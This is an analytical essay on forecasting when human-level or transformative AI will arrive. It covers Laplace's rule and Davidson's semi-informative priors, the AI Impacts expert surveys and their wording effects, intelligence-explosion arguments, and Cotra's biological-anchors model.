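Armstrong and Sotala's most striking finding, that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their public data had no column for expertise, and that they had apparently used one recording whether a prediction relied on expert authority instead of a model or an argument. As a result, some people, including Kurzweil and Good, appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

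Armstrong then counted the predictions again by type of forecaster. The habit of predicting AI in about twenty years was real, but much more common among researchers working specifically on AGI. They put AGI 10 to 25 years away in 54% of their predictions, compared with 27% for other AI researchers.

People who volunteer predictions in public may also be unusually optimistic. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* is a cleaned-up version of the same collection, and the dates in its 65 entries are very roughly a decade earlier than those similar people gave in surveys. People with exciting views have more reason to announce them, so the failed predictions may make the whole field look more reckless than it was. They are still a good reason to distrust any single confident date.

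### Ways to estimate the date

Muehlhauser and Salamon warn that anyone's gut feeling about when AI will arrive is "probably wrong", a line Muehlhauser repeated in a 2013 article for MIRI. They cite studies in which nearly everyone except weather forecasters was overconfident. Experts in other fields often did little better than chance, and simple formulas outperformed them. Structured ways of pooling expert opinion had not proved useful over long periods, and prediction markets had rarely been tested on new technology.

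A reader of one of their drafts pointed out that someone who thinks dangerous AI is quite likely might still bet against it at any odds, because money would be worthless if such AI arrived. The market price would then be a poor measure of what people believed.

The authors also consider methods that rely less on anyone's opinion, and find a weakness in each:

| Method | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Project when computers will match the brain's raw power | The software may not be ready. Vinge, who had used this method, later acknowledged the problem |
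| Project when people will be able to emulate a brain | The answer depends on how finely the emulation must copy the brain |
| Track the share of human abilities that machines have matched | Nobody knows how to divide up or weigh the abilities, and progress may come in spurts |
| Measure progress per unit of research effort instead of per year | The amount of effort may jump, and nobody knows how much work remains |
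| Count the years of failure since AI research began | The answer ignores how close researchers have come |

Muehlhauser and Salamon illustrate spurts in progress with a child learning calculus. Someone who watched an infant's progress might predict that it would learn calculus in the year 3000, but the child learns it at 17. To illustrate the effect of research effort, they describe a man digging a ten-kilometre ditch. At a hundred metres a day he needs a hundred days, but far fewer if twenty people join him. The ditch example also shows the method's main weakness, because the man knows how much he has to dig, while AI researchers don't know how much work human-level AI will take.

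Muehlhauser and Salamon don't think these weaknesses excuse anyone from making a forecast. People have to decide whether to fund AI safety research, and whether funding it is sensible depends partly on how soon they should expect AI.

### The two 90% bounds

Muehlhauser and Salamon conclude that it seems misguided to be 90% confident that AI will arrive this century, given the history of false predictions and the many things that could slow progress. They think being 90% confident that it won't arrive also seems wrong, because researchers had already passed many difficult tests, better hardware and automated science could speed up their work, and brain emulation might be a fairly straightforward engineering problem.

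In an early draft, Muehlhauser and Salamon warned against confidence that AI would arrive in the coming decade. They later extended this warning to the whole century, which is a much stronger claim because it means everyone should leave more than a 10% chance that AI arrives after 2100 or never.

The two bounds still leave a great deal open. Suppose that the chance of AI arriving is the same every year, starting in 2012:

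| Chance of AI by 2100 | Chance each year | Chance within 20 years | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.12% | 2% | about 2590 |
| 90% | 2.6% | 41% | about 2038 |

Someone choosing a career or writing a law would treat these two forecasts very differently. Chalmers's credence of a little over one half is well within the bounds. Superforecasters in a tournament described in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, which also fits as long as they would not have gone above 90% for 2100. But *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* cites surveys in which AI researchers' median date for a 90% chance of human-level AI was 2075, so at least half of those answers were more confident than Muehlhauser and Salamon thought reasonable.

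Muehlhauser and Salamon admit that their claim "is not scientific", because technological forecasting is not advanced enough, but they believe it is reasonable. Knowing when AI arrived wouldn't settle whether they were right, because the claim is about how much confidence the evidence of 2012 justified. Their evidence supports wide uncertainty, but it doesn't favour limits of 10% and 90% over 5% and 95%. A reader of the late draft said it wasn't clear how they got from their review of methods to a significant probability of AI this century. The complaint is fair, because the last step is a judgement.

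The lower bound matters more to what Muehlhauser and Salamon recommend. A chance above 10% that human-level AI arrives this century is enough to make a case for studying its risks now, whether the chance is 15% or 85%. They need the upper bound mainly to avoid repeating Simon's mistake.

In 2013, Muehlhauser restated the argument using two different periods. He wrote that nobody could be confident that AI would come within 30 years, or that it would take more than 100. A blogger replied that human-level AI would certainly arrive by 2045.

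### Fifty-six tosses of a coin

Muehlhauser and Salamon turn only one method on their list into a simple formal model, the count of years since AI research began. They start at the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which most people treat as the beginning of the field, and imagine a coin tossed every year since then to decide whether AI arrives. Nobody knows how the coin is weighted, but 56 years without AI provide some evidence about the weighting.

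If the chance of AI were 10% each year, the probability of 56 years in a row without it would be 0.9⁵⁶, or about 0.3%. If the chance were 1% each year, the probability would be 0.99⁵⁶, or about 57%. The record therefore favours a 1% yearly chance over a 10% one by about 200 to 1, which is strong evidence that AI was not about to arrive. But it is weak evidence about whether AI will take centuries or far longer. A yearly chance of 0.5%, which means an average wait of 200 years, would produce 56 years without AI about 76% of the time. A chance so small that the average wait is two million years would do so almost every time.

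A forecast from this model also depends on how plausible each weighting was before the first toss. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession assumes that every chance of success from 0% to 100% was equally likely at the start. Under this rule, the chance of success on the next try after n failures is 1/(n + 2). After 56 failed years, that is 1/58, or about 1.7%.

The estimated chance of AI in any given year falls slightly with each year that passes without it, so the chance of going 20 more years without AI is 57/58 × 58/59 × … × 76/77. Nearly everything cancels, leaving 57/77, or 74%. The chance of AI within 20 years of 2012 is therefore 26%. The same calculation over the 88 years to 2100 leaves 57/145, or 39%, so the chance of AI by then is 61%.

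That result falls between the two 90% bounds, but it depends heavily on when the count begins:

| Start of the count | Failed years by 2012 | Chance of AI within 20 years | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800, during the Industrial Revolution | 212 | 9% | 29% |
| 1950, Alan Turing's paper on machine intelligence | 62 | 24% | 58% |
| 1956, the Dartmouth conference | 56 | 26% | 61% |
| 2008, the first conference on AGI | 4 | 80% | 95% |

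Moving the start date from 1956 to 1950 makes little difference to the forecast, but moving it to 2008 would raise the forecast greatly, putting it above the upper bound. This is because four failures are weak evidence about a chance of success that could have been anything. The rule can't determine the right start date, which depends on when people began trying seriously enough for their failures to be informative.

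### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Tom Davidson developed the idea much further in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He defines AGI as computer programs that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Laplace's rule, applied to the 64 years without AGI from 1956 to 2020, gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson thinks this is too high because the rule gives absurdly high probabilities for the early years. Someone using it at Dartmouth would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year and a 91% chance within ten.

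The early forecasts also depend on the length of each try. If a try lasts a month instead of a year, the chance of success in the first ten years rises from 91% to 99%. The length matters much less after decades of failure. In the 2012 calculation, the chance of AI within 20 years stays at 26% whether a try lasts a month or a year.

Davidson replaces the rule's hidden assumptions with four choices that a forecaster has to make openly:

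- when serious research began
- what counts as one try
- how likely the first try was to succeed
- how quickly failures should change the estimate

The last choice uses imaginary past results, which Davidson calls virtual successes and failures. Laplace's rule is equivalent to starting with one of each. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives an example in which the chance of success on the first try is 1 in 100. After 100 failures, the chance falls to 1 in 200 with one virtual success but only to 1 in 110 with ten, because ten represent a firmer initial opinion.

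The chance of success on the first try affects the result most. Davidson estimates it from how long other ambitious technologies took and how rarely inventions have transformed work and society. He chooses about 1 in 300 per year, which is equivalent to starting with one virtual success and 299 virtual failures. His plausible range is 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Adding the 64 real failures gives 363 failures, so the chance of no AGI in the next 16 years is 363/379, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 4%.

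Davidson then measures tries by research inputs instead of years. If each 1% increase in the total amount of AI research counts as a try, the central estimate rises to 8%. If each 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power used to develop an AI system counts instead, the estimate rises to 15%. Both inputs were growing quickly, so the years to 2036 contain more tries than they would if each year counted as one. He combines the three measures, puts some weight on a start date of 2000, and assigns an initial 10% probability to AGI being impossible to build.

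| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

Davidson's low estimate for 2100 amounts to 95% confidence that AGI will not arrive this century, a degree of confidence that Muehlhauser and Salamon had ruled out. His central estimate leaves room for AGI this century but is only a third of the 61% that Laplace's rule gives. Most of the difference comes from assumptions about what a reasonable person would have expected before AI research began. Davidson says he chose many of the inputs by intuition, and readers can enter their own in an online tool.

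He also concludes that decades of failure are not, by themselves, a strong reason to think AGI is unlikely soon, which resembles their lower bound. To give AGI much less than a 5% chance of arriving by 2036, someone would need to have expected in 1956 that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

Davidson calls the result a "semi-informative prior", meaning a starting point that forecasters should adjust for other evidence. It leaves out how capable AI systems are and how quickly they are improving. The November 2026 forecasters who gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance before 2028, assuming no deliberate slowdown, were using that kind of evidence. Their figures are far above even Davidson's high estimate for 2036, which shows how much such evidence can change a forecast without implying that his calculation was wrong.

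### Why an explosion might follow

The second claim, that human-level AI has a good chance of leading to an intelligence explosion, depends mainly on advantages that digital minds would have over people. Unlike brains, software can run on faster hardware. Once people have built one AI, they can copy it onto as many computers as they can afford. They can also edit it and test the new versions quickly. All of this would speed up recursive self-improvement. Chalmers's argument requires gains in intelligence to bring proportionate gains in design ability, but speed and copying could multiply the amount of research even if they didn't.

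Salamon and Bostrom were similarly careful with economic history. In early prehistory, output took about a million years to grow enough to support another million people at subsistence level. By 5000 BC the same growth took two centuries, and the modern world economy adds as much every ninety minutes. They acknowledged that earlier accelerations don't show that AI will cause another, and concluded only that today's pace doesn't guarantee that progress will stay slow after AI arrives.

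Muehlhauser and Salamon also discuss the last tasks left to automate, which are bottlenecks of the kind that Thorstad later cited against an intelligence explosion. If people still had to do 1% of AI research at their usual speed, the work could go at most 100 times faster. Automating that last 1% would remove the limit, so progress could jump at that point.

Whether there would be a sudden jump depends on what the last tasks are. Better software could take over checking code or choosing experiments, but it can't build a new chip factory overnight. The case for a jump is therefore strongest if software alone can drive most progress.

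Hanson has long doubted a more specific version of the hypothesis, in which one small team finds a big improvement in AI design and its system quickly outgrows the rest of the world. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, called him one of the best-informed critics of such a "local" explosion. His doubts don't refute the chapter's second claim, because faster progress across many companies and countries could still satisfy it.

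### Draft readers and Hanson's response

Muehlhauser posted drafts of the chapter on the forum LessWrong under the username lukeprog. *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft #2* (2011) began by stating that humans "may" create human-level AI this century. A reader called lessdazed complained, "This sentence says so little." Strictly speaking, "may" is compatible with any probability above zero. But lessdazed suggested writing instead that many experts believe humans may create such AI as early as this century, which kept the word "may" and added an appeal to authority.

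The same reader, lessdazed, also thought parts of the draft were too persuasive. The draft quoted Chalmers's view that the singularity "is" of great practical interest. The reader called this "dark arts", LessWrong slang for manipulative persuasion, because "is" treats a possible event as real, and preferred "would be". The reader also objected to the phrase "philosophical puzzles" because it suggests that the problems have solutions. These complaints are compatible with the one about "may", since the reader wanted a more informative forecast without wording that encouraged people to believe it for no stated reason.

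In a later draft, Muehlhauser and Salamon wrote that there was a significant probability of AI this century. One reader suggested a better solution, which was to give a probability density function, a curve showing how likely AI was to arrive at each date. The curve would have shown where between 10% and 90% their estimate fell, but it would also have required a precision that their review of forecasting methods gave them little reason to claim.

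In his published response, reproduced in *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*, Hanson set aside the timing and likelihood of AI as "mostly irrelevant" to Muehlhauser and Salamon's concerns. He thought their worry was a much older one, that as change accelerates, people live to see younger generations with more power and different values, and conflict between the generations grows. To make the point, he quoted their warning about AI but replaced the words for machines with "descendants".

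Muehlhauser and Salamon wanted to slow the development of powerful AI until people knew how to give it stable and desirable goals. Hanson called this "value totalitarianism", comparing it to political totalitarianism, in which a central power controls society in detail to prevent unwanted change. He feared the concentration of power needed to stop every other team from building AI with unapproved values, but he accepted that the approach deserved consideration.

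The person who reposted Hanson's response replied that calling a nuclear weapon or a computer virus our descendant would not mean we should treat it like a child, and that someone would first have to show that AI resembles children in the ways that matter. Another reader argued that human generations rarely have both the power and the desire to exterminate their ancestors, but AI might.

Hanson's warning about concentrated power is reasonable even if one rejects the comparison with children. But he went too far in calling timing mostly irrelevant, because his own argument depends on how fast things change. Parents and institutions have many chances to adapt if values and power shift over three centuries, but people may have almost none if the shift happens within a few years of the first human-level AI.

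## Surveys of AI researchers: how the question changes the answer

Muehlhauser and Salamon distrusted any one person's intuition about when AI would arrive. Asking thousands of researchers might help, because the average of many noisy guesses is sometimes fairly accurate even when most of them are not. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the largest such survey, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, since 2016. The two medians for human-level AI mentioned earlier, 2047 and 2116, both come from its 2023 wave.

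### Who answered, and what AI Impacts asked them

In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts invited people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences, to take its survey. In 2023 it added four more venues, and the number of respondents almost quadrupled. The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that the questions barely changed, so the three surveys can be compared.

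The main question in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The researchers asked respondents to ignore tasks where being human is intrinsically an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". They also asked them to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so the answers are conditional forecasts.

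Other respondents were asked about the full automation of labour. An occupation is fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labour arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable". This question included the same instructions about juries and feasibility, but not the one about scientific activity.

| Wave | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of full automation of labour by |
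|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

A fourth wave followed in December 2024. AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose subtitle ends "sooner than we thought".

Five in six of the people invited in 2023 did not take part. Most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which is reassuring, but the people who answered in each group may still have had unusual opinions. The mix of respondents affects the forecast date, since those who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others.

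*What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reported the first results, with an HLMI date of 2059, and described the timeline as about eight years shorter than in 2016. The wait had fallen from 45 years to 37, but six years had passed between the surveys, so the date had moved only two years, from 2061 to 2059. Small corrections to the code and data later changed the 2022 date to 2060, which left a difference of one year.

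The next change was much larger. Between 2022 and 2023, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier. Some movement was reasonable, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out in the meantime. The researchers had apparently changed their minds much less about the steps towards these goals, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song. For the 32 specific tasks included in both waves, the date moved earlier by an average of only one year, and for eleven of them it moved later.

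### All tasks and all occupations

The 69-year gap between the two dates in 2023 is hard to justify. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that do every task better than people can also do every occupation better. Full automation of labour should therefore arrive no later than HLMI, but respondents in all three of these waves put it more than sixty years later.

In the 2023 survey, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question and a different 774 answered the one about occupations, so no individual had to contradict themselves to produce this result. But AI Impacts had assigned people to the questions at random, so the two groups should have held much the same opinions.

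Grace and colleagues don't know the cause but suggest several possibilities. Some respondents may have thought "occupations" included physical work but "tasks" didn't. Some may have answered about when employers would adopt the machines, despite the instructions. The missing condition about scientific activity could also matter if respondents expected a war or another disaster to interrupt research.

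The possibility of a disaster could explain the whole gap between the two forecasts only if respondents thought a disaster very likely. The 2023 forecast for full automation of labour was a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. If the probability rose evenly between those dates, it was about 15% in 2047, when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) had a 50% chance. Even if a disaster would rule out full automation entirely, respondents would need to have put the chance of one by 2047 at about 70% to bring 50% down to 15%.

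The order of the questions may be a better explanation. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to name an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone who has only read "every task". If so, the later date comes from thinking more carefully about what full automation requires, though it might also come from dwelling too much on one difficult case.

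Journalists mostly had to choose between the two dates. VentureBeat used the HLMI forecast in its headline, giving a 50% chance that AI would beat humans at all tasks in 20 years. With the forecast for occupations, the figure would have been 92 years. Grace had acknowledged the same problem in 2022, writing that her headline figure was "biasedly" leaving out the answers about labour. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, called the 2023 wave "a very large survey full of contradictions".

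Many outlets ignored the dates. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines in early January 2024 were all variations on a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity.

### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

A survey can ask for a probability distribution over dates in two ways. It can fix the probabilities and ask for the years by which there is a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, or it can fix the years and ask for the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 50 years. Someone with a settled opinion would give the same distribution either way.

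AI Impacts asked a random half of the respondents to supply years for given probabilities, and the other half to supply probabilities for given years. In 2023, the 50% date for HLMI was 2040 in the first group and 2057 in the second. The headline date of 2047 comes from combining the two groups with equal weight, because nobody knows which version of the question is more accurate. The 2016 and 2022 surveys showed the same effect.

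The answers may differ because each version rules out a different way of expressing doubt. A respondent who suspects that HLMI will never arrive can write 5%, 10% and 20% when the years are fixed, but has to supply a year for 90% when the probabilities are fixed. Naming that year may lead the respondent to treat HLMI as more or less inevitable. The choice of years may matter too, since a list that stops at 50 years could make 10 years seem soon and a low probability for it seem sensible.

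### What "50% by 2047" can mean

Possibly no respondent wrote "50% by 2047", and the number doesn't measure an opinion that researchers held before AI Impacts contacted them. If they had held one, the wording of the question would have made little difference. Most had probably never assigned probabilities to dates for HLMI, and they worked out an answer on the spot from whatever the question brought to mind, so the date depends on the questionnaire as well as on AI.

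Other answers in the survey were steadier. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of its methods, points out that it asked about outcomes like human extinction in four ways in 2023, and that the median was 5% for three of them and 10% for the other. But agreement among similar questions is a weak test of whether wording affects the answers. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Karger and others in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on whether the question included examples of low-probability events.

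Comparisons between survey waves are more reliable than any single date, because the wording biases each wave in the same way. The combined figure for both versions of the question was 37 years in 2022, and even the longer of the two 2023 figures was only 34 years. Forecasts therefore did move earlier, whichever version one prefers.

The level of the forecast is much less certain. Across both versions and both definitions, the most one can reasonably say is that AI researchers in 2023, as a group, thought machines might surpass people at everything within a couple of decades, but might also take most of a century or longer. A policymaker who planned around 2047 alone would be relying on an arbitrary choice of wording.

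### From three answers to one curve

Each respondent gives only three pairs of a year and a probability, and AI Impacts combines thousands of these pairs into a single curve. It first fits a gamma distribution to each person's three points. Gamma distributions are lopsided curves that start at zero and have a long tail to the right. Two numbers determine each curve, one for its shape and one for how far it stretches.

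A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't match three answers exactly. If someone gives HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 100, a gamma curve that passes through the last two points would already have reached 10% after about one year. The fitted curve will therefore miss some or all of the person's answers.

AI Impacts then averages the probabilities from all the fitted curves for each year. The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%, which is not the same as the average of the respondents' 50% dates.

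The method of combining individual forecasts can matter a lot. For example, three people might each think HLMI has a constant chance of arriving every year, with median dates 10, 50 and 100 years away.

| Method | 50% date | Chance within 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Average the three probabilities for each year | 34 years away | 13% |
| Take the middle probability for each year | 50 years away | 7% |

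The average of the three medians would be 53 years. Averaging the probabilities gives 34 years instead, because the first person becomes nearly certain early on, while the other two still give HLMI a moderate chance. Averaging also hides differences of opinion at the near end of the curve. The 2023 survey's 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 could come from everyone giving it about 10%, or from a fifth of respondents giving it 50% and the rest giving it 0%.

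In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) examined these choices using the 2023 answers. He replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three of a person's points. The combined result hardly changed, so the awkward fit is a minor problem. To combine the curves he took the median probability for each year, though he thought the mean was also reasonable. Conveniently, the median gives the same curve whether one combines people's probabilities for a given year or their years for a given probability.

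Adamczewski also pooled the answers about tasks with those about occupations, and this matters far more. In his version, the median expert gives full automation a 20% chance of being feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The published HLMI forecast reached 50% by 2047. Both results come from the same survey, and an analyst could defend either.

Pooling the answers leaves one date to quote, so writers aren't tempted to pick whichever suits their argument. But if many respondents misread the question about occupations as one about adoption, the pooled forecast includes their mistake. Pooling also hides the gap between the two dates, which is the strangest result in the survey, so anyone who uses the pooled figure should report both dates next to it.

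His most useful advice is to give two points on the curve, such as 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103, instead of the single year with a 50% chance. A reader can't mistake two points for a fixed date. Two points can also reveal changes that one point conceals. Between 2016 and 2023, the 50% date for full automation of labour moved earlier, but the 10% date moved later, so whether researchers seem to have come to expect automation sooner or later depends on which date is reported.

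Two points on a combined curve still don't show how much experts disagree, because the curve looks the same whether each expert is unsure or they are confident of different answers. When AI Impacts asked 671 respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive, 44% said "not much", 46% "a moderate amount" and 10% "a lot".

### The intelligence explosion questions

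The survey also asked what would happen after HLMI, a step for which Chalmers gave no probability. One question presented an argument much like Good's: if AI systems do nearly all research and development, they will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and this feedback loop "could" make progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. Respondents said how likely the argument was to be "broadly correct", and the median answer in 2016, 2022 and 2023 was the middle band, 41–60%.

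That answer is less informative than it looks, because someone could accept that the loop "could" have this effect and still think an explosion unlikely. Two further questions avoided this problem because they were about outcomes at set times after HLMI.

| Outcome (median answers, 2023) | Within 2 years of HLMI | Within 30 years of HLMI |
|---|---|---|
| Explosive technological progress | 20% | 80% |
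| AI vastly better than humans | 10% | 60% |

Chalmers defined "soon after" as within decades. On that timescale, the median respondent thought vastly superhuman AI somewhat more likely than not, though few expected it quickly. Over both periods, respondents thought explosive progress more likely than vastly superior AI. This makes sense if large numbers of merely human-level systems could greatly speed up research, as some of Thorstad's critics have argued.

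All of these answers assume that HLMI already exists, so the overall chance of an explosion by any given date is lower.

The medians barely changed in seven years. Only the 30-year figure for vastly better AI moved, having been 50% in 2016. Researchers may have had stable opinions, but people also tend to answer such questions with round numbers, and a median of 20% stays at 20% until many of them switch to another round number. HLMI dates moved 13 years earlier in one year while these answers did not change, so whatever persuaded researchers that HLMI was closer did not alter their view of what would follow.

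Interviews suggest that AI researchers' opinions differ by workplace. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from universities and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, held in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the people at the leading companies, who see the newest systems first but also have more reason to believe in their own products. Twenty-five people are too few to measure the difference reliably, but a survey's results on this subject could depend on how many of its respondents work at such companies.

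### A forecast that came due early

Most of the survey's long-range forecasts will remain untested for decades, but one already appears out of date. AI Impacts asked when AI would be able to solve long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. In 2023 the combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2050. Todd reports that the median estimate in December 2024 was about 2054.

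AI appears to have solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, in September 2026, the same month AI Impacts published the 2054 estimate. Formal validation could take several years. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people who predicted anything like this. He did so in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

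Under the survey's definition, a task is feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it in less than a year if it chose to. If the solution is correct, AI therefore reached this milestone some time before September.

A median of 2054 doesn't rule out success in 2026, so how badly the forecast did depends on how much probability respondents gave to the early years. If they thought the chance was the same every year, a median about 30 years away implies a chance of roughly 4% by September 2026, close to Todd's own estimate of 7% by the end of 2027. If they thought the yearly chance started low and rose, as in many gamma curves, the chance by September 2026 could easily be below 1%. The success is much better explained by researchers having misjudged how fast AI was improving at mathematics, though events with a 4% chance do happen.

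The failure doesn't show that the HLMI date is wrong by a similar amount. HLMI requires machines to do every task, including physical ones such as wiring a new house, which the 2023 respondents put 17 years away. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a formal proof and give the system immediate feedback. Checking a day's work by an electrician or a manager takes more effort.

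It does cast doubt on the respondents' sense of which abilities are hard for machines. Their forecasts were already slightly inconsistent. In 2023 they gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2047, but did not give the same chance of machines solving a famous mathematical problem until 2050. When AI Impacts asked which existing occupation would be among the last that machines could take over, the largest group of answers (91) named jobs in computing and mathematics.

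## Cotra's biological anchors and the dispute over whether such numbers mean anything

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, tried to calculate when sufficiently powerful AI would arrive, rather than survey researchers for their guesses. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, and then when somebody would be able to afford it. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author of *AI 2027*, calls her draft the landmark AI forecast of the early 2020s, but thinks its main date was about twenty years too late.

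Cotra forecast the arrival of "transformative AI", meaning software that would make the world economy grow about ten times faster, at 20–30% a year, if people used it everywhere it was profitable. She took the factor of ten from the Industrial Revolution. This definition is based on AI's effect on the economy, so her dates aren't directly comparable with those for HLMI or TED-AI.

### Six guesses about the cost of training

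Training an AI means adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its behaviour, until it does well on a large set of examples. Researchers measure the computation this takes in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. Nobody knew how many FLOP transformative AI (TAI) would need, so Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, derived possible answers from six comparisons with biology.

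The simplest is the lifetime anchor, which compares training an AI to a person growing up. Cotra estimated that a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and that people take about a billion (10⁹) seconds, or 32 years, to become fully productive. Multiplying the two gives 10²⁴ FLOP, only about ten times what DeepMind had used to train AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft.

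Cotra thought the true requirement would be higher because machines learn less efficiently than people. The language model GPT-3, for example, had trained on about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of reading. She therefore multiplied the estimate by a thousand, a factor she admitted choosing "somewhat arbitrarily", which raised it to 10²⁷. She reasoned that if an amount close to AlphaStar's were enough, some company would already have built transformative AI, so she ruled out the lowest amounts. This moved the median to about 10²⁸.

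The evolution anchor covers all the computation in animals' brains since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was about as simple as a nematode worm, with 10²¹ of them alive at any time, each performing 10⁴ FLOP per second. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, that comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Three other anchors assume a neural network that performs about ten times as many operations per second as a brain. They differ in the "horizon length", which is roughly how long the network has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well. A prediction of the next word can be checked almost immediately, but judging how well a network ran a business might take a year. The total computation for training is the computation per second multiplied by the seconds per example and the number of examples, so a horizon a thousand times longer requires about a thousand times as much computation. Cotra called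 the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty and considered anything from a second to several years plausible.

| Anchor | What training resembles | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One person growing up | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Training a brain-sized network on tasks of seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Training a network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, on tasks of a year or more | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
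| Medium horizon | Training a brain-sized network on tasks of minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Training a brain-sized network on tasks of hours to decades | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The weights are Cotra's judgements of how plausible each anchor is. They add up to 90%, and Epoch AI explains that she reserved the other 10% for the possibility that all six anchors are far too low. Critics found the evolution anchor especially strange, but it has little effect on the median. If the weights are added up starting with the anchor that needs the least compute, the total passes 50% within the medium-horizon anchor. Alexander notes that the forecast barely changes if one keeps only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days.

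### From computation to a date

Cotra combined this distribution with forecasts of how much companies would spend on training, how quickly computation would get cheaper, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the amount needed. Multiplying the three trends gives the growth of "effective compute", which counts an algorithm that halves the computation needed as a doubling of chips.

A rough version of the calculation starts with GPT-3, the most advanced system of 2020, which took about 10²³ FLOP to train. The medium-horizon anchor is about 11.5 factors of ten higher. By Alexander's account, Cotra's assumptions implied that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, or 0.56 factors of ten. At that rate, closing the gap would take about 21 years, until 2041. Cotra's full model gave later dates, mainly because she expected spending growth to slow and improvements in algorithms to run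 out eventually.

Her best guess was a 10% chance that enough computation would be affordable by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, an earlier summary by Alexander. Cotra rounded the median to 2050. She also ran the model with more conservative and more aggressive assumptions:

| | Conservative | Best guess | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2036 | 2% | 18% | 45% |
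| Chance by 2100 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Median date | 2090 | 2050 | 2040 |

Cotra attached many caveats. When she posted the work in September 2020, in a note titled *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that the numbers were "very much in flux" and that the conclusions were not Open Philanthropy's institutional view. She also asked readers not to spread the main graphs on social media. In the draft itself, she wrote that she had done "very little research" into algorithmic progress, the part of the model she had spent the least time on.

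She also pointed out that the model estimates when people could afford to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020, not when it will arrive. She expected its probabilities to be too high for dates only a few years away, because shortages of data or slow testing could delay a system that was already affordable. She expected them to be too low for distant dates, because someone would probably have found another method by then. These caveats were unusually informative because they included the likely direction of the errors.

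### How the forecast has fared

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040, so the expected wait had fallen from 30 years to 18 in two years. When she, Kokotajlo and Erdil compared forecasts for remote work in 2023, her median was between theirs. Alexander guesses that her timelines had shortened further by February 2026.

The model's own forecast has moved further. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a successor that allowed for AI speeding up AI research, which brought the median forward from 2053 to 2043. Two years later John Crox used Epoch AI's measurements to compare the model's inputs with what had happened since 2020. The figures here come from Alexander's account of that comparison, except for the middle row, which is derived from the other two.

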